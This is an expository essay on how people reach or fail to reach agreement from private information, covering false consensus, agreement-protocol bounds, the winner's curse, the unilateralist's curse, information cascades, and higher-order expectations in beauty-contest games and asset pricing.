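Suppose Ann and Ben each toss a fair coin in private and estimate the chance that the coins match. Each will estimate one half, whichever side their own coin shows, so they learn nothing by announcing their estimates, however often they do it. If they told each other what they had tossed, they would know whether the coins match. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, call this kind of agreement a false consensus.

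Lehrer and Samet (2011), in *Agreeing to agree*, ask when two people can have common knowledge of the same estimate without being certain. Their first example has the same structure as the coins: each of two firms knows only whether it is profitable itself, and estimates the chance that both are profitable or neither is. With finitely many states, some common prior allows such an agreement only if it can be common knowledge that neither person can tell whether the event has happened. The coins meet this condition. But if the prize required Ann's coin to be tails and Ben's to be heads, Ann would say "0" whenever she tossed heads, and Ben would learn her result.

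The false consensus also disappears if one coin is slightly biased. If Ben's coin lands heads 51% of the time, Ann puts the chance of a match at 51% when she has heads and 49% when she has tails, so Ben can work out what she tossed from her estimate. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that cases like the fair coins are rare, in that with probability 1 the first step of their procedure brings both people to the estimate they would have reached by sharing all their information.

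But that result depends on exact announcements. If Ann rounds to the nearest ten per cent, she says "50%" in both cases, and Ben learns nothing. People seldom give probabilities to several decimal places, so false consensus is probably more common in practice than the theorem suggests.

### When agreement pools the evidence

Kong and Schoenebeck proved that there is no false consensus when people's private evidence is independent once the outcome is known. Two laboratories that test a patient for the same disease meet this condition if their errors are unrelated. Ann's and Ben's coins do not meet it, because once we know that the coins match, we can infer Ben's from Ann's.

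The proof measures how much each person's private evidence would add to what is already public. Under this condition, several people's evidence together never adds more than the sum of what each person's would add alone. When everyone nearly agrees, each person's evidence would add very little, so all of it together can't add much either. The fair coins don't meet the condition, because each person's evidence adds nothing alone but the two together determine the answer.

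*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) uses a related condition based on diminishing returns. Learning Ann's evidence must improve an estimate less for someone who already has Ben's evidence than for someone who doesn't, and this must stay true however the conversation narrows down what each of them might have seen. Under this condition, two people who nearly agree are also close to the estimate they would have made with all their evidence. They also can't drift far apart again later, as they could without the condition.

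The guarantee is numerically weak. Frongillo and colleagues measure disagreement, ε, as a quarter of the average squared gap between the two estimates, which lie between 0 and 1. Their average squared distance from the pooled estimate is at most 10 times the cube root of ε. To be sure of a typical error below 0.1, Ann and Ben would have to agree to within about 0.00006. This is a worst-case bound, so many conversations should do much better.

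Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, remove the need for a prior by letting two parties learn from a long series of cases. In one example, the parties are a doctor, who notices a patient's mood, and a predictive model trained on large amounts of data. For each case, the two exchange predictions but not the facts behind them, then learn the outcome. Their predictions end up about as accurate as the best method in a chosen class that uses both sets of facts, provided that a "weak learning" condition holds. The condition is that whenever a method in that class beats a constant guess, some method that uses only one party's facts must also beat the constant guess, even if only slightly.

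Collina and colleagues also prove that when two ideal reasoners share a common prior, the estimate they agree on is at least as accurate as the best linear function of both people's information, with no further condition on the prior. This doesn't help with the fair coins, because the best linear function there is always one half.

### How long agreement takes

Aaronson found that two people can agree to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ after exchanging at most a constant times 1/(δε²) messages, however much they know. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the limit is 1,000 times that constant, whether each person knows ten facts or ten million. He had begun his work expecting that honest people might disagree because reaching agreement takes too long.

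To see why, suppose an outsider shares the common prior but hears only the announcements. As long as Ann and Ben are likely to disagree by a lot, each round of announcements reduces the outsider's average error by at least some minimum amount. That error can't fall below zero, so this can happen only a limited number of times. Ann and Ben don't have to give exact numbers and can just say whether their estimates are well above the outsider's, well below it or about the same. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) finds that announcing only actions can also be enough, with a bound of the order of 1/(εδ) rounds, however many quantities the agents' beliefs cover.

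For N people who pass messages through a network, Aaronson's bound becomes Nd²/(δε²), where d is the largest number of links a message needs to get between any two people. The calculations are a bigger obstacle than the messages. Aaronson's method for people with limited computing power takes time that grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), which equals a billion when δ and ε are both 0.1. He acknowledges that this is not practical.

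All these bounds for ideal reasoners assume a common prior. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, studies people and AI systems that start without one and have to agree on several quantities. For N agents, M quantities and at most D possible states for each quantity, this number of messages is enough, up to a constant factor:

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

For two agents and one quantity, the bound is on the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²). The second term is 10,000 when ε and δ are both 0.1, but D, the number of states, doubles with every additional yes-or-no fact, so thirty such facts give more than a billion states. Part of Nayebi's proof shows that the agents can find a common prior with high probability, so the procedure is most useful if they are willing to adopt one.

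Agreement can also be the wrong goal when people make a decision together. Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, study agents who see different things but share the same reward. In some of their examples, the agents immediately agree on which action is best, but that action is a poor choice. If perfect decisions require 10 bits of communication (ten yes-or-no answers), the agreed action may earn as little as 1/32 of the maximum possible reward.

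Waiting until the agreed action will never change doesn't solve the problem. It guarantees a reward of at least this size, but can take a number of rounds proportional to the number of observations each agent might have made. With 1,000 possible observations, it could take about 1,000 rounds, even though Ann could have described her observation in 10 bits.

Bedaywi and colleagues instead design the conversation around the decision. They sort each agent's possible observations into a limited number of classes that approximately preserve how well each action does on average. The agents then announce only these classes. If a good short conversation exists, an algorithm can find, in a reasonable time, a conversation that does nearly as well, although the one it finds may be exponentially longer than the best one. Some increase of this kind is unavoidable unless P = NP, which most computer scientists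 doubt.

Requiring only that a short conversation exists is weaker than the conditions used by Frongillo and colleagues and by Collina and colleagues, and the fair coins meet this requirement. If Ben has to decide whether to bet on a match, Ann can tell him everything he needs by saying "heads" or "tails".

### Different priors and strategic speakers

Without a common prior, agents may still disagree after sharing everything they know. Suppose Ann initially gives a drug a 50% chance of working and Ben gives it 20%. They see the same trial result, which is four times as likely if the drug works. Ann moves to 80% and Ben to 50%. Each understands why the other disagrees, and neither would learn anything from another announcement.

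Aaronson, following an argument by Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, replies that something must have caused the two priors to differ. If it was a teacher or a career, Ann and Ben can go back to what they would have believed before that influence. If it was their genes, Ann has to ask why she should trust an opinion she would not hold if she had been born with Ben's. This gives her good reason not to treat her own prior as special, but it doesn't tell them which shared prior to use. The assumption of a common prior can at least be tested, since Samet showed that people's higher-order expectations reveal whether they have one.

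People may also misread each other's announcements. The forum post *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement* objects that Ann can tell what Ben's number rules out only if she knows exactly how he groups the states, and he has to know that she knows this. One mistake can ruin the exchange, so it seems much easier for them to share their evidence directly. Aumann answers that a full description of a state includes how each person gets information, so they can treat uncertainty about the groups as uncertainty about the state. The theorem then still holds, but the list of states becomes enormous. For people who can share their evidence, the post's advice to do so is more practical.

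Aumann also assumed that people trust each other's announcements. If Ben wants Ann to fund the project and would say "14" whatever he had found, his announcement gives her no evidence about what he found. Ann should ignore it if she knows his motive, and he may mislead her if she doesn't.

Hiding information is harder when people have to back their claims with money. Lehrer and Samet describe how two people with different estimates may both be willing to bet, but learn from each other's willingness until one refuses. Suppose Ann owns the nine-state project, the true state is 1, and Ben offers her 5 for it. From his offer, she learns that the state is 1, 2, 3 or 4. She would refuse if she knew the state was 4, so when she says she is willing to sell, Ben learns that the project is worth only 4 on average and withdraws his offer.

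Payments can also affect when people speak. In a prediction market, traders earn money by moving the price closer to the truth. Kong and Schoenebeck show that traders whose evidence is independent once the outcome is known should reveal it as early as possible. This same condition prevents false consensus. With the fair coins, however, Ann and Ben would each do better to wait for the other to go first. The first person to reveal a coin earns nothing, because the chance of a match is still one half, and the second earns the whole reward for settling the question.

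## Updating on estimates inferred from what others do

People often act on their estimates without announcing them. Ann may see only that Ben made a bid, bought a share or left a project alone, and have to infer what he knew. Even if she has to choose before seeing what he did, she can still learn from him by valuing the option on the assumption that her choice will affect the outcome. If her choice affects the outcome only when Ben has acted in a particular way, she should work out what that action would reveal about his evidence and combine it with her own.

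### Bidding for a prize of unknown value

Suppose a prize is worth x₁ + x₂ to whoever wins it. Ann sees only x₁ and Ben sees only x₂, and each number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Both submit sealed bids. The higher bidder wins and pays the lower bid, so Ann's bid affects whether she wins but not the price she pays if she does.

Ann can lose money by bidding her estimate, even though that seems natural. Ben's number is 0.5 on average, so if hers is x, she estimates the prize at x + 0.5. When she sees 0.2, she bids 0.7. If Ben follows the same rule, she wins only when his number is below 0.2. She then pays his number plus 0.5 for a prize worth his number plus 0.2, so she loses 0.3 every time she wins.

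She mistakenly uses the average of Ben's number over all cases, although she wins only when his number is lower than hers. Economists call this the winner's curse.

A small change in Ann's bid matters only if Ben's bid is almost equal to hers. If both use the same rule and higher numbers lead to higher bids, equal bids mean equal numbers. If Ann's number is x, the prize is then worth x + x, so she should bid 2x. Suppose Ben's number is y and he bids 2y. If Ann wins, she pays 2y for a prize worth x + y, so she gains x − y, which is positive when her number is higher. A bid of 2x wins in exactly those cases. The rule is therefore the best reply to itself, which makes it a fixed point. *Almost Common Values Auctions Revisited* (Levin and Kagel, 2003) adds that neither bidder regrets the result, because the loser would have lost money by outbidding the winner.

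| Ann's number | Naive bid | Equilibrium bid | Ann's profit if she wins, both naive | Ann's average profit if she wins, both in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.45 |

The correction can raise the bid as well as lower it. If Ann sees 0.9, she ties with Ben only when he has also seen 0.9, so her naive bid is too low. Naive bidders still make money on average in this auction, but the winner's profit is half what it would be in equilibrium. The winner pays an average of 0.83 for a prize worth 1 on average, compared with 0.67 in equilibrium.

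The economist Robert Wilson had worked out how to bid for a prize worth the same to everyone (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2020). Milgrom and Weber (1982), in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, extended this to prizes whose value also depends on personal taste, such as paintings. They write v(x, y) for the prize's expected value to a bidder who has seen x when the highest number any rival has seen is y. If the winner pays the second-highest bid, the equilibrium bid is v(x, x). In Ann and Ben's auction, v(x, y) is x + y, so the bid is again 2x. If a third bidder joins and the prize is worth the sum of all three numbers, the bid is 2.5x, because the third number is below x and averages x/2.

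Milgrom and Weber assume that bidders are in the same position and indifferent to risk, and that a high estimate by one bidder doesn't make high estimates by the others less likely. Under these assumptions, an ascending auction with three or more bidders usually brings the seller more than sealed bids. Each bidder who drops out reveals something about the prize, so the remaining bidders have less reason to fear overpaying if they win, and they bid higher. For a similar reason, the seller does best by always publishing any expert appraisals it has.

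The assumption that bidders are in the same position matters a lot when there are only two. Levin and Kagel explain that if the prize is worth even slightly more to Ben, he wins every time. Ann bids only x, and the average price falls from 0.67 to 0.5. Because Ben values the prize more, he and Ann can't both be indifferent to winning at the same price, so he always bids higher to break a tie. The effect of Ben's advantage becomes gradual once a third bidder joins. It was also gradual among the people who played the two-bidder game in *Second‐Price Auctions with Asymmetric Payoffs* (Avery and Kagel, 1997), where the disadvantaged bidders bid far more than equilibrium theory predicts and lost money on average.

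### When anyone can act for everyone

A similar problem arises when several people want what is best for everyone and any one of them can act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Most think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference.

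Suppose publishing is truly worth −1, and each scientist's reading of its value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. One scientist working alone reads a positive value and publishes 16% of the time. With five, the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − F(1)⁵ = 1 − 0.841⁵ ≈ 58%

where F(1) is the chance that an error is below 1. Nobody is selfish, and the readings are right on average, but the group's action depends on the highest one. A power of veto creates the opposite problem, because the lowest reading then decides.

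Each scientist can correct for this without talking to the others. Her decision matters only if nobody else publishes, so she should ask what publishing is worth if everyone else's reading was too low to act on. Suppose that before anyone studies the question, the true value V is normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Everyone publishes if their reading is above some threshold T. The formula that Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, give for the average result of this rule with N people is

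∫ V φ(V) [1 − Φ(T − V)ᴺ] dV

Here φ is the normal density, Φ(T − V) is the chance that one person's reading is below T, and the part in square brackets is the chance that somebody publishes. The best threshold is where a small change in T no longer changes the result. Differentiating with respect to T and setting the answer to zero gives

∫ V φ(V) φ(T − V) Φ(T − V)ᴺ⁻¹ dV = 0

The factor φ(T − V) reflects how likely a scientist is to read exactly T, and the last factor is the chance that the other N − 1 all read less than T. So at the best threshold, publishing has an expected value of zero for a scientist who reads T and assumes that everyone else read less, which is the same rule as for auctions.

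The threshold is 0 for one person, 0.54 for two, and about 1 for four. A scientist who reads 0.54 would value publishing at 0.27 if she were alone, because the reading and her starting belief are equally precise. If a colleague could also publish, her valuation falls to 0 when she supposes that the colleague read less than 0.54.

For five people, the equation gives a threshold of about 1.13. The table compares this with the other remedies that Bostrom and colleagues discuss, under the same assumptions.

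| Rule for five people | Chance of acting if the act is worth −1 | Chance of acting if it is worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on any positive reading | 58% | over 99% |
| Only the tallest person may act | 16% | 84% |
| Each uses the corrected threshold | 8% | 95% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| Everyone pools their readings | 1% | 99% |

Pooling information works best, but people who could act alone may not know about each other, and sharing the information may be the act in dispute. Voting also requires communication. The threshold doesn't, but people have to know how many others could act and how reliable everyone's readings are. Letting the tallest person decide is a deliberately silly rule that requires no calculation and still removes most of the harm. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest deferring to existing laws and customs, or imagining how a vote would go and acting on the result.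 They summarise their approach as "comply in action, defy in thought", meaning that someone who follows these rules can keep their own opinion.

One objection is that history owes a lot to people who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that a vote including outsiders might have supported Ellsberg. They also accept that correcting for the curse could make things worse where people are already too deferential.

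*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that acting on your own reading isn't an equilibrium. In its example, a paper is equally likely to be good or harmful, and each scientist privately gets a verdict of "good" or "bad" that is right 75% of the time. If five scientists all follow their verdicts, one who gets "good" should suppose that the other four got "bad", which leaves only a 4% chance that the paper is good, so she stays silent. But if everyone reasons this way and stays silent whatever their verdict, she can learn nothing from the others' silence and should publish.

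The solution is to randomise. With fifteen scientists, each scientist whose verdict is "good" publishes with a probability of about 15%. The group then publishes a harmful paper 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone follows their own verdict, but it also suppresses a good paper 18% of the time. On average it is wrong in 30% of cases, while a single scientist chosen in advance would be wrong in 25% and a majority vote in only 2%. Rational inference therefore helps much less here than in the earlier model, where scientists could choose to act only on the strongest readings, because two possible verdicts don't distinguish strong readings from weak ones.

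### Why a willing partner is bad news

When Ann and Ben bet against each other, each should wonder why the other is willing. Milgrom and Stokey illustrate this in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982) with a bet that depends on five possible signals. Suppose Ben pays Ann a dollar if a project succeeds, and she pays him a dollar if it fails.

| Signal | Chance of this signal and success | Chance of this signal and failure | What Ann knows | What Ben knows |
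|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5% | 15% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 5% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 15% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 5% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

If the signal is 3, Ann thinks the project has a two-thirds chance of success and Ben thinks it has a two-thirds chance of failure. Both accept the bet if they consider only their own evidence, and they still accept if they reason one step further. Ann checks whether Ben would want the bet on signal 4 as well as on 3, finds that he would, and concludes that she can learn nothing from his willingness.

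If they carry the reasoning through, the bet is worth nothing to either of them. Ben refuses when he knows the signal is 1. So when Ann knows it is 1 or 2, his acceptance would mean that it is 2. The project fails three times in four on signal 2, so she refuses. Ben likewise refuses when he knows the signal is 4 or 5. When the signal is 3, Ann realises that Ben would accept only if it is 3 and not 4. The project is equally likely to succeed or fail on signal 3, so anyone who dislikes risk even slightly turns the bet down.

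Milgrom and Stokey prove that this holds generally. Suppose people have already made every trade that benefits them all, and then receive private information. If they agree on how likely each piece of evidence would be in each state of the world, they can't have common knowledge of a further trade that everyone accepts and somebody strictly gains from. Otherwise, they could have agreed in advance to make that trade only in the states where they would have this common knowledge. That agreement would have been an improvement before anyone learned anything, which contradicts the assumption that they had already made every beneficial trade. Unlike Aumann's theorem, the result allows people to start with different opinions about the states.

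The theorem rules out only trade based purely on private information. People can still trade shares to insure themselves or raise cash, or because they read the same evidence differently. But Milgrom and Stokey also argue that price changes reveal what traders know, which leaves unclear how information gets into the price if nobody trades on it. *More on Arrow’s Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that they assume the answer, because their traders can already calculate the equilibrium price. In some markets, no price is consistent with what everyone would infer from it.

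### Copying the people ahead

Ben's choice should raise Ann's estimate of what the same choice is worth to her by more if she wouldn't be competing with him. But she has to allow for the possibility that he was copying someone too. In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how a long line of sensible people can end up copying a mistake.

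Suppose a new product is equally likely to be good or bad. People decide in turn whether to buy it. Each has a private signal that is right two-thirds of the time, and sees what everyone before them chose but not why. If the evidence is evenly balanced, they follow their own signal.

The first person follows her signal, and so does the second. If both buy, the third person can infer that both had good signals. Even if his own is bad, the product has a two-thirds chance of being good, so he buys it. The fourth person knows that the third would have bought it whatever his signal, so she learns nothing from his choice and is in the same position as he was. She and everyone after her also buy, which is called an information cascade.

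The first two people both have the right signal with probability 4/9 and both have the wrong one with probability 1/9. Otherwise their signals cancel out and the next pair starts over. So one cascade in five is wrong, however long the line. If a hundred people had pooled their signals, they would almost never be wrong. An observer who counts a hundred purchases as a hundred pieces of evidence is making a serious mistake, because those purchases may reflect only two people's signals.

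### What people do in experiments

Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects, each jar worth $8, to business students in Boston. Across 48 auctions, four in each of twelve classes, the students' average guess was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so winners lost about $2 on average (Thaler 1988). The winners were the students whose guesses were far too high. General optimism can't explain their losses, because the typical student guessed too low.

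The winner's curse is harder to find outside the laboratory. Milgrom and Weber mention three petroleum engineers who blamed it for the low profits oil companies made on offshore fields in the 1960s. Others have made similar claims about book rights, baseball players and company takeovers. Kagel warns that field data are too unreliable to settle the matter, and that an oil company might complain about the curse to get its rivals to bid less. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* cites a 2003 study of US federal auctions by Kenneth Hendricks and colleagues, which found that firms allowed for the curse impressively well.

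Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, offer an explanation for the laboratory results. They assume that people correctly predict how often others will take each action, but underestimate how much those actions depend on what others know. If c measures the size of this mistake, from 0 for none to 1 for ignoring the connection completely, the bid in Ann and Ben's auction is

(1 − c) × 2x + c × (x + 0.5)

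With c at one half, Ann bids 0.55 when she sees 0.2, halfway between the equilibrium bid and the naive one. The same mistake leads people to accept bets like the one on signal 3. Eyster and Rabin found that positive values of c fit a broad range of experiments better than zero does. This is good evidence that the standard theory is missing something, although a model with an adjustable number has an advantage in any such comparison.

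People who neglect what others know would also be expected to copy others too little, and there is evidence that they do. In 1997, Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt ran a cascade game in which players took turns guessing which of two urns was being drawn from. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the early guesses made it rational to follow. But *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined data from 13 experiments and looked at cases where players would have earned most by going against their own signal. Most players got these wrong. Weizsäcker calculated that they earned 53% of what was possible, only slightly more than they would have by choosing at random.

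On average, players abandoned their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, although anything better than even odds should have been enough. In the product example, the third person faces odds of exactly 2 to 1, so a typical player might not join the cascade. Not joining makes that player more likely to choose wrongly, but it helps those who come later, because they can learn something new from a choice that depends on a private signal.

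In *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) criticise how Weizsäcker tested for rationality. He estimated from the data how reliable the signals were, although the experimenters had told the players the true figures. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues argue that this can make rational players look irrational, and use the true figures instead.

There is also evidence that neglecting other people's information doesn't fully explain overbidding. *The Common Probability Auction Puzzle* (2022) compares ordinary auctions, where bidders are unsure what the prize is worth, with auctions where they are unsure how likely they are to receive a prize of known value. The two are strategically equivalent, so a bidder who ignores what winning reveals should overbid in both. Subjects overbid substantially when the value was uncertain but bid in line with equilibrium when the probability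 was uncertain. The experiments traced the difference to how people estimated the prize's value, not to how they bid once they had an estimate.

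## Valuing an option by what others will value it at

So far, Ann has treated other people's estimates as evidence about what an option is worth. But if she plans to sell a share next month, she also needs to predict what buyers will pay for it, even if she thinks they will be wrong. This is dependence through action, because the buyers' valuations affect what they pay her. If the buyers also plan to sell, they need to predict what the next buyers will pay, as in Keynes's beauty contest.

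### Balancing the facts against the crowd

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, turn the beauty contest into a game with exactly one solution. Each person in a large population chooses a number. They want it to be close to an unknown fact, such as the value of a project, and also close to the numbers that others choose. The coordination weight, r, is the share of the payoff that depends on matching others. It lies between 0 and 1. The penalty for each gap grows with its square, so Ann does best to choose

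(1 − r) × her estimate of the fact + r × her estimate of the average choice

Everyone sees the same public signal, y, with precision α. Each person also sees a private signal, x, with precision β, and the errors in these signals are unrelated. Nobody has any other information, so Ann's estimate of the fact is (αy + βx)/(α + β).

To estimate the average choice, Ann needs to know how others use their signals. Suppose they all give a weight of k to their private signal and 1 − k to the public one. The private errors cancel out in a large population, so the average choice is k × the fact + (1 − k) × y. Ann already knows y, so she only has to put in her estimate of the fact. Her best choice then gives her private signal a weight of

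(1 − r + rk) × β/(α + β)

At the fixed point, Ann uses her signals in the same way as everyone else, so this weight equals k. Solving for k and subtracting it from 1 gives the weight on the public signal:

α / (α + (1 − r)β)

People therefore act as if their private signals were less precise than they really are, by a factor of 1 − r. If the two signals are equally precise, the weights are:

| Coordination weight r | Weight on public signal | Weight on private signal |
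|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

Ann's estimate of the fact still gives both signals equal weight. She leans towards the public signal only because it better predicts what others will choose.

The regress leads to the same answer. With r at 0.5, suppose everyone starts by choosing their own best estimate, so the private weight is 0.5. The best reply to that has a private weight of 0.375, and the next two best replies have weights of 0.344 and 0.336. The weights converge to one third.

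Morris and Shin show that the bias reverses when people want to be different from each other, so they rely too much on their private signals. For example, firms choosing how much to produce may want to produce less when they expect their rivals to produce more. If each person's best choice is their estimate of the fact minus half their estimate of the average choice, the public signal gets only 40% of the total weight when the public and private signals are equally precise.

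### Estimates of estimates

A single person's expectations obey the law of iterated expectations. If Ann will learn more tomorrow, her best guess today of tomorrow's estimate is her current estimate. The same rule doesn't generally hold for a group's average expectation when people have different information, so the average expectation of the average expectation can differ from the average expectation.

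Suppose the public signal is 0, the true value is 10 and both kinds of signal are equally precise. The private signals average 10, so people's estimates average 5. Ann, whose private signal is 10, estimates the value at 5, so she expects other people's private signals to average 5 and their estimates to average 2.5. Across the population, the average expectation of the average estimate is also 2.5, and the third-order average expectation is 1.25.

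In general, the average expectation of order n is

y + (β/(α + β))ⁿ × (the fact − y)

Estimates move closer to the public signal at every order because people all know that signal exactly but must estimate everyone else's private evidence.

These numbers also give the average choice. If we replace the average choice in Ann's rule with what produces it, again and again, the first-order average expectation gets a weight of 1 − r, the second-order one gets (1 − r)r, the third-order one gets (1 − r)r², and so on. With r at 0.5, the sum is

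½ × 5 + ¼ × 2.5 + ⅛ × 1.25 + … = 2.5 + 0.625 + 0.156 + … = 3.33

This is one third of the way from the public signal to the true value, the same fraction as the private weight. The first three terms add up to 3.28, so stopping there would make little difference in this case.

Allen and colleagues describe the same calculation as a Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only on where it is now. We can picture this as a token that starts on the true value. At each step, it has a 50% chance of moving to the public signal, where it then stays. After three steps, the chance that it is still on the true value is one eighth, which is the weight of the true value in the third-order average expectation.

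With other distributions, a step can move the average away from the public signal. But if people share a common prior, expectations of very high order always approach the estimate based on public information alone.

### Can better public information do harm?

In Morris and Shin's game, the part of the payoff that rewards matching is zero-sum, so whatever Ann gains by being closer to the crowd, others lose. The group as a whole does best when choices are close to the fact. The average squared distance from it is

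(α + (1 − r)²β) / (α + (1 − r)β)²

More precise private signals always reduce this error, but more precise public signals can increase it. The table shows the average squared error when the private signals have a precision of 1.

| Precision of public signal | Error if r = 0 | Error if r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| No public signal | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 0.89 | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
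| 2 | 0.33 | 0.41 |

When people mainly want to match each other, a poor public signal makes their choices worse than no public signal. Each person sensibly follows it because others will, so its error affects everyone. Morris and Shin see a similar risk when governments publish rough early statistics. They report that Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures because noise in the monthly figures was making financial markets too volatile.

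Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, a comment that shares the original's title, argues that the same model actually favours openness. Making the public signal slightly more precise does harm only if r is above one half and

α/β < (2r − 1)(1 − r)

The right-hand side is at most 1/8, when r is 0.75, so the public signal must be less than an eighth as precise as one person's private signal. Svensson thinks this is very unlikely for central banks, which spend far more on analysing the economy than any private agent does. He also finds that having a public signal is better than having none whenever its precision is more than 2r − 1 times that of a private signal, so an equally precise one always helps.

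Morris, Shin and Tong accept these conclusions in *Social Value of Public Information*, a reply to Svensson, but point out that the second threshold can still be high, at 0.8 when r is 0.9. They also drop the assumption that public and private errors are unrelated. In their example, a mistaken piece of conventional wisdom affects everyone's private signal. A central bank has two equally precise sources, one of which contains the same mistake at twice the strength. If r is 0.5 and the bank publishes only its independent source, the average squared error of people's choices is 0.347. If it publishes the average of both sources, the variance of the public signal's error halves, but the average squared error of people's choices rises to 0.389, because the shared mistake now affects both the public and private signals.

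This result depends on how strongly the mistake affects the bank's source. Svensson argues that the mistake should affect that source no more strongly than it affects the private signals, as would happen if the bank collected and averaged those signals. In that case, publishing the bank's best estimate reduces the error to 0.2.

Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, compare how much people want to coordinate with how much coordination would be best for the group. In Morris and Shin's game, people coordinate too much because matching each other has no value for the group. Investors entering a new industry, where each one's investment makes the others' more productive, also follow public news closely. But they coordinate less than would be best for them as a group, so better public information always helps. The same best-reply formula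 can therefore describe both a game where public information does harm and one where it can't.

Angeletos and Pavan also find that both public and private information can do harm when an economy would perform badly even if everyone knew all the facts, because better information may then move people closer to a bad outcome. In *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, James and Lawler (2007) let the central bank act on the economy directly as well as make announcements, and their results strengthen Morris and Shin's case against disclosure. Svensson is right about the original model with unrelated errors, but his conclusion doesn't carry over to every setting where people want to match each other.

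### Prices that depend on resale

Allen and colleagues apply average expectations to an asset that makes a single payment in the future. Traders buy when young and sell when old, so they care about the next price and not the final payment. If we ignore risk, today's price is the average expectation of tomorrow's price, which is the average expectation of the price the day after, and so on. With a public signal of 0, a true value of 10 and equal precision, the prices are:

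| Time until payment | Price | Average estimate of the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Three periods | 1.25 | 5 |
| Two periods | 2.5 | 5 |
| One period | 5 | 5 |
| Payment date | 10 | 10 |

Until the last period before payment, the price is lower than the average trader's estimate of what the asset will pay. A trader who could wait for the payment might think 1.25 was a bargain, but one who has to sell in the next period cares more about what buyers will think then, which is Keynes's point about professional investors.

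In the table, nobody learns anything before the payment date. The full model includes risk aversion, a randomly changing supply of the asset, and traders who learn from past prices. In that model, prices still differ from the average estimate of the asset's value, and they respond more slowly than that estimate when the true value changes. Allen and colleagues compare this with the momentum found in asset returns over about one to twelve months. The resemblance is suggestive, but it doesn't show that higher-order expectations cause momentum.

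The model also assumes that traders have short horizons. Allen and colleagues argue that the same concern can affect people who live longer, because they may want to spend some of their savings before the asset pays out, or because professional managers with short horizons invest their money.

Bacchetta and van Wincoop (2008), in *Higher Order Expectations in Asset Pricing*, study a share that pays dividends indefinitely. Its price depends on the first-order average expectation of the next dividend, the second-order expectation of the one after that, and so on. Their "higher-order wedge" is the difference between this price and what it would be if first-order expectations replaced all the higher-order ones. In the table, the wedge two periods before payment is 2.5 − 5 = −2.5.

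Bacchetta and van Wincoop show that the whole wedge depends on investors' average mistake about other people's private signals, which is a simpler explanation than an endless chain of expectations. In the example above, traders think the private signals average 5 when they average 10. Suppose public news makes a company look better than it is. Most investors then have private evidence that is worse than the news, and each concludes that others probably have more favorable evidence. They expect the market to be too optimistic tomorrow, so they buy today and push the price up.

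The wedge makes prices less volatile but weakens their connection to future dividends. It is largest when private signals are of moderate quality, and Bacchetta and van Wincoop find that it can be large. It can disappear even when investors have different information. If investors form a hierarchy in which each group knows everything less-informed groups know, higher-order expectations reduce to first-order ones.

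### What endless expectations reveal

Following expectations of expectations far enough can also show whether people have a common prior. The economist Dov Samet proved this in 1998. *Iterated expectations, compact spaces, and common priors* (Hellman, 2011) retells his illustration, in which Adam and Eve are economists who have heard different news about IBM. Someone asks each of them what return they expect on its shares, then what answer they expect the other gave, and so on. This produces two chains of expectations, one starting with Adam's estimate and the other with Eve's.

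Samet proved that, with a finite number of states, Adam and Eve have a common prior if and only if the two chains converge to the same number for every quantity. This number is the quantity's expected value under the common prior.

The nine-state project from earlier pays 12 in states 3 and 4. In state 1, the chain that starts with Ann's estimate goes 4, 4, 4, 3.67, 3.67, 3.39, and the one that starts with Ben's goes 6, 6, 5, 5, 4.33, 4.33. Both approach 2⅔, the average payoff over all nine states, so private information eventually has no effect.

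Before the trial of the drug discussed earlier, Ann's prior that it works is 50% and Ben's is 20%. They know each other's views and have no private evidence. If a project pays 10 when the drug works and nothing otherwise, Ann values it at 5 and Ben at 2. Ben expects Ann's estimate to be 5, she expects him to expect this, and so on, so the chain that starts with her estimate stays at 5. Because their priors differ, the chain that starts with Ben's estimate has a different limit, 2.

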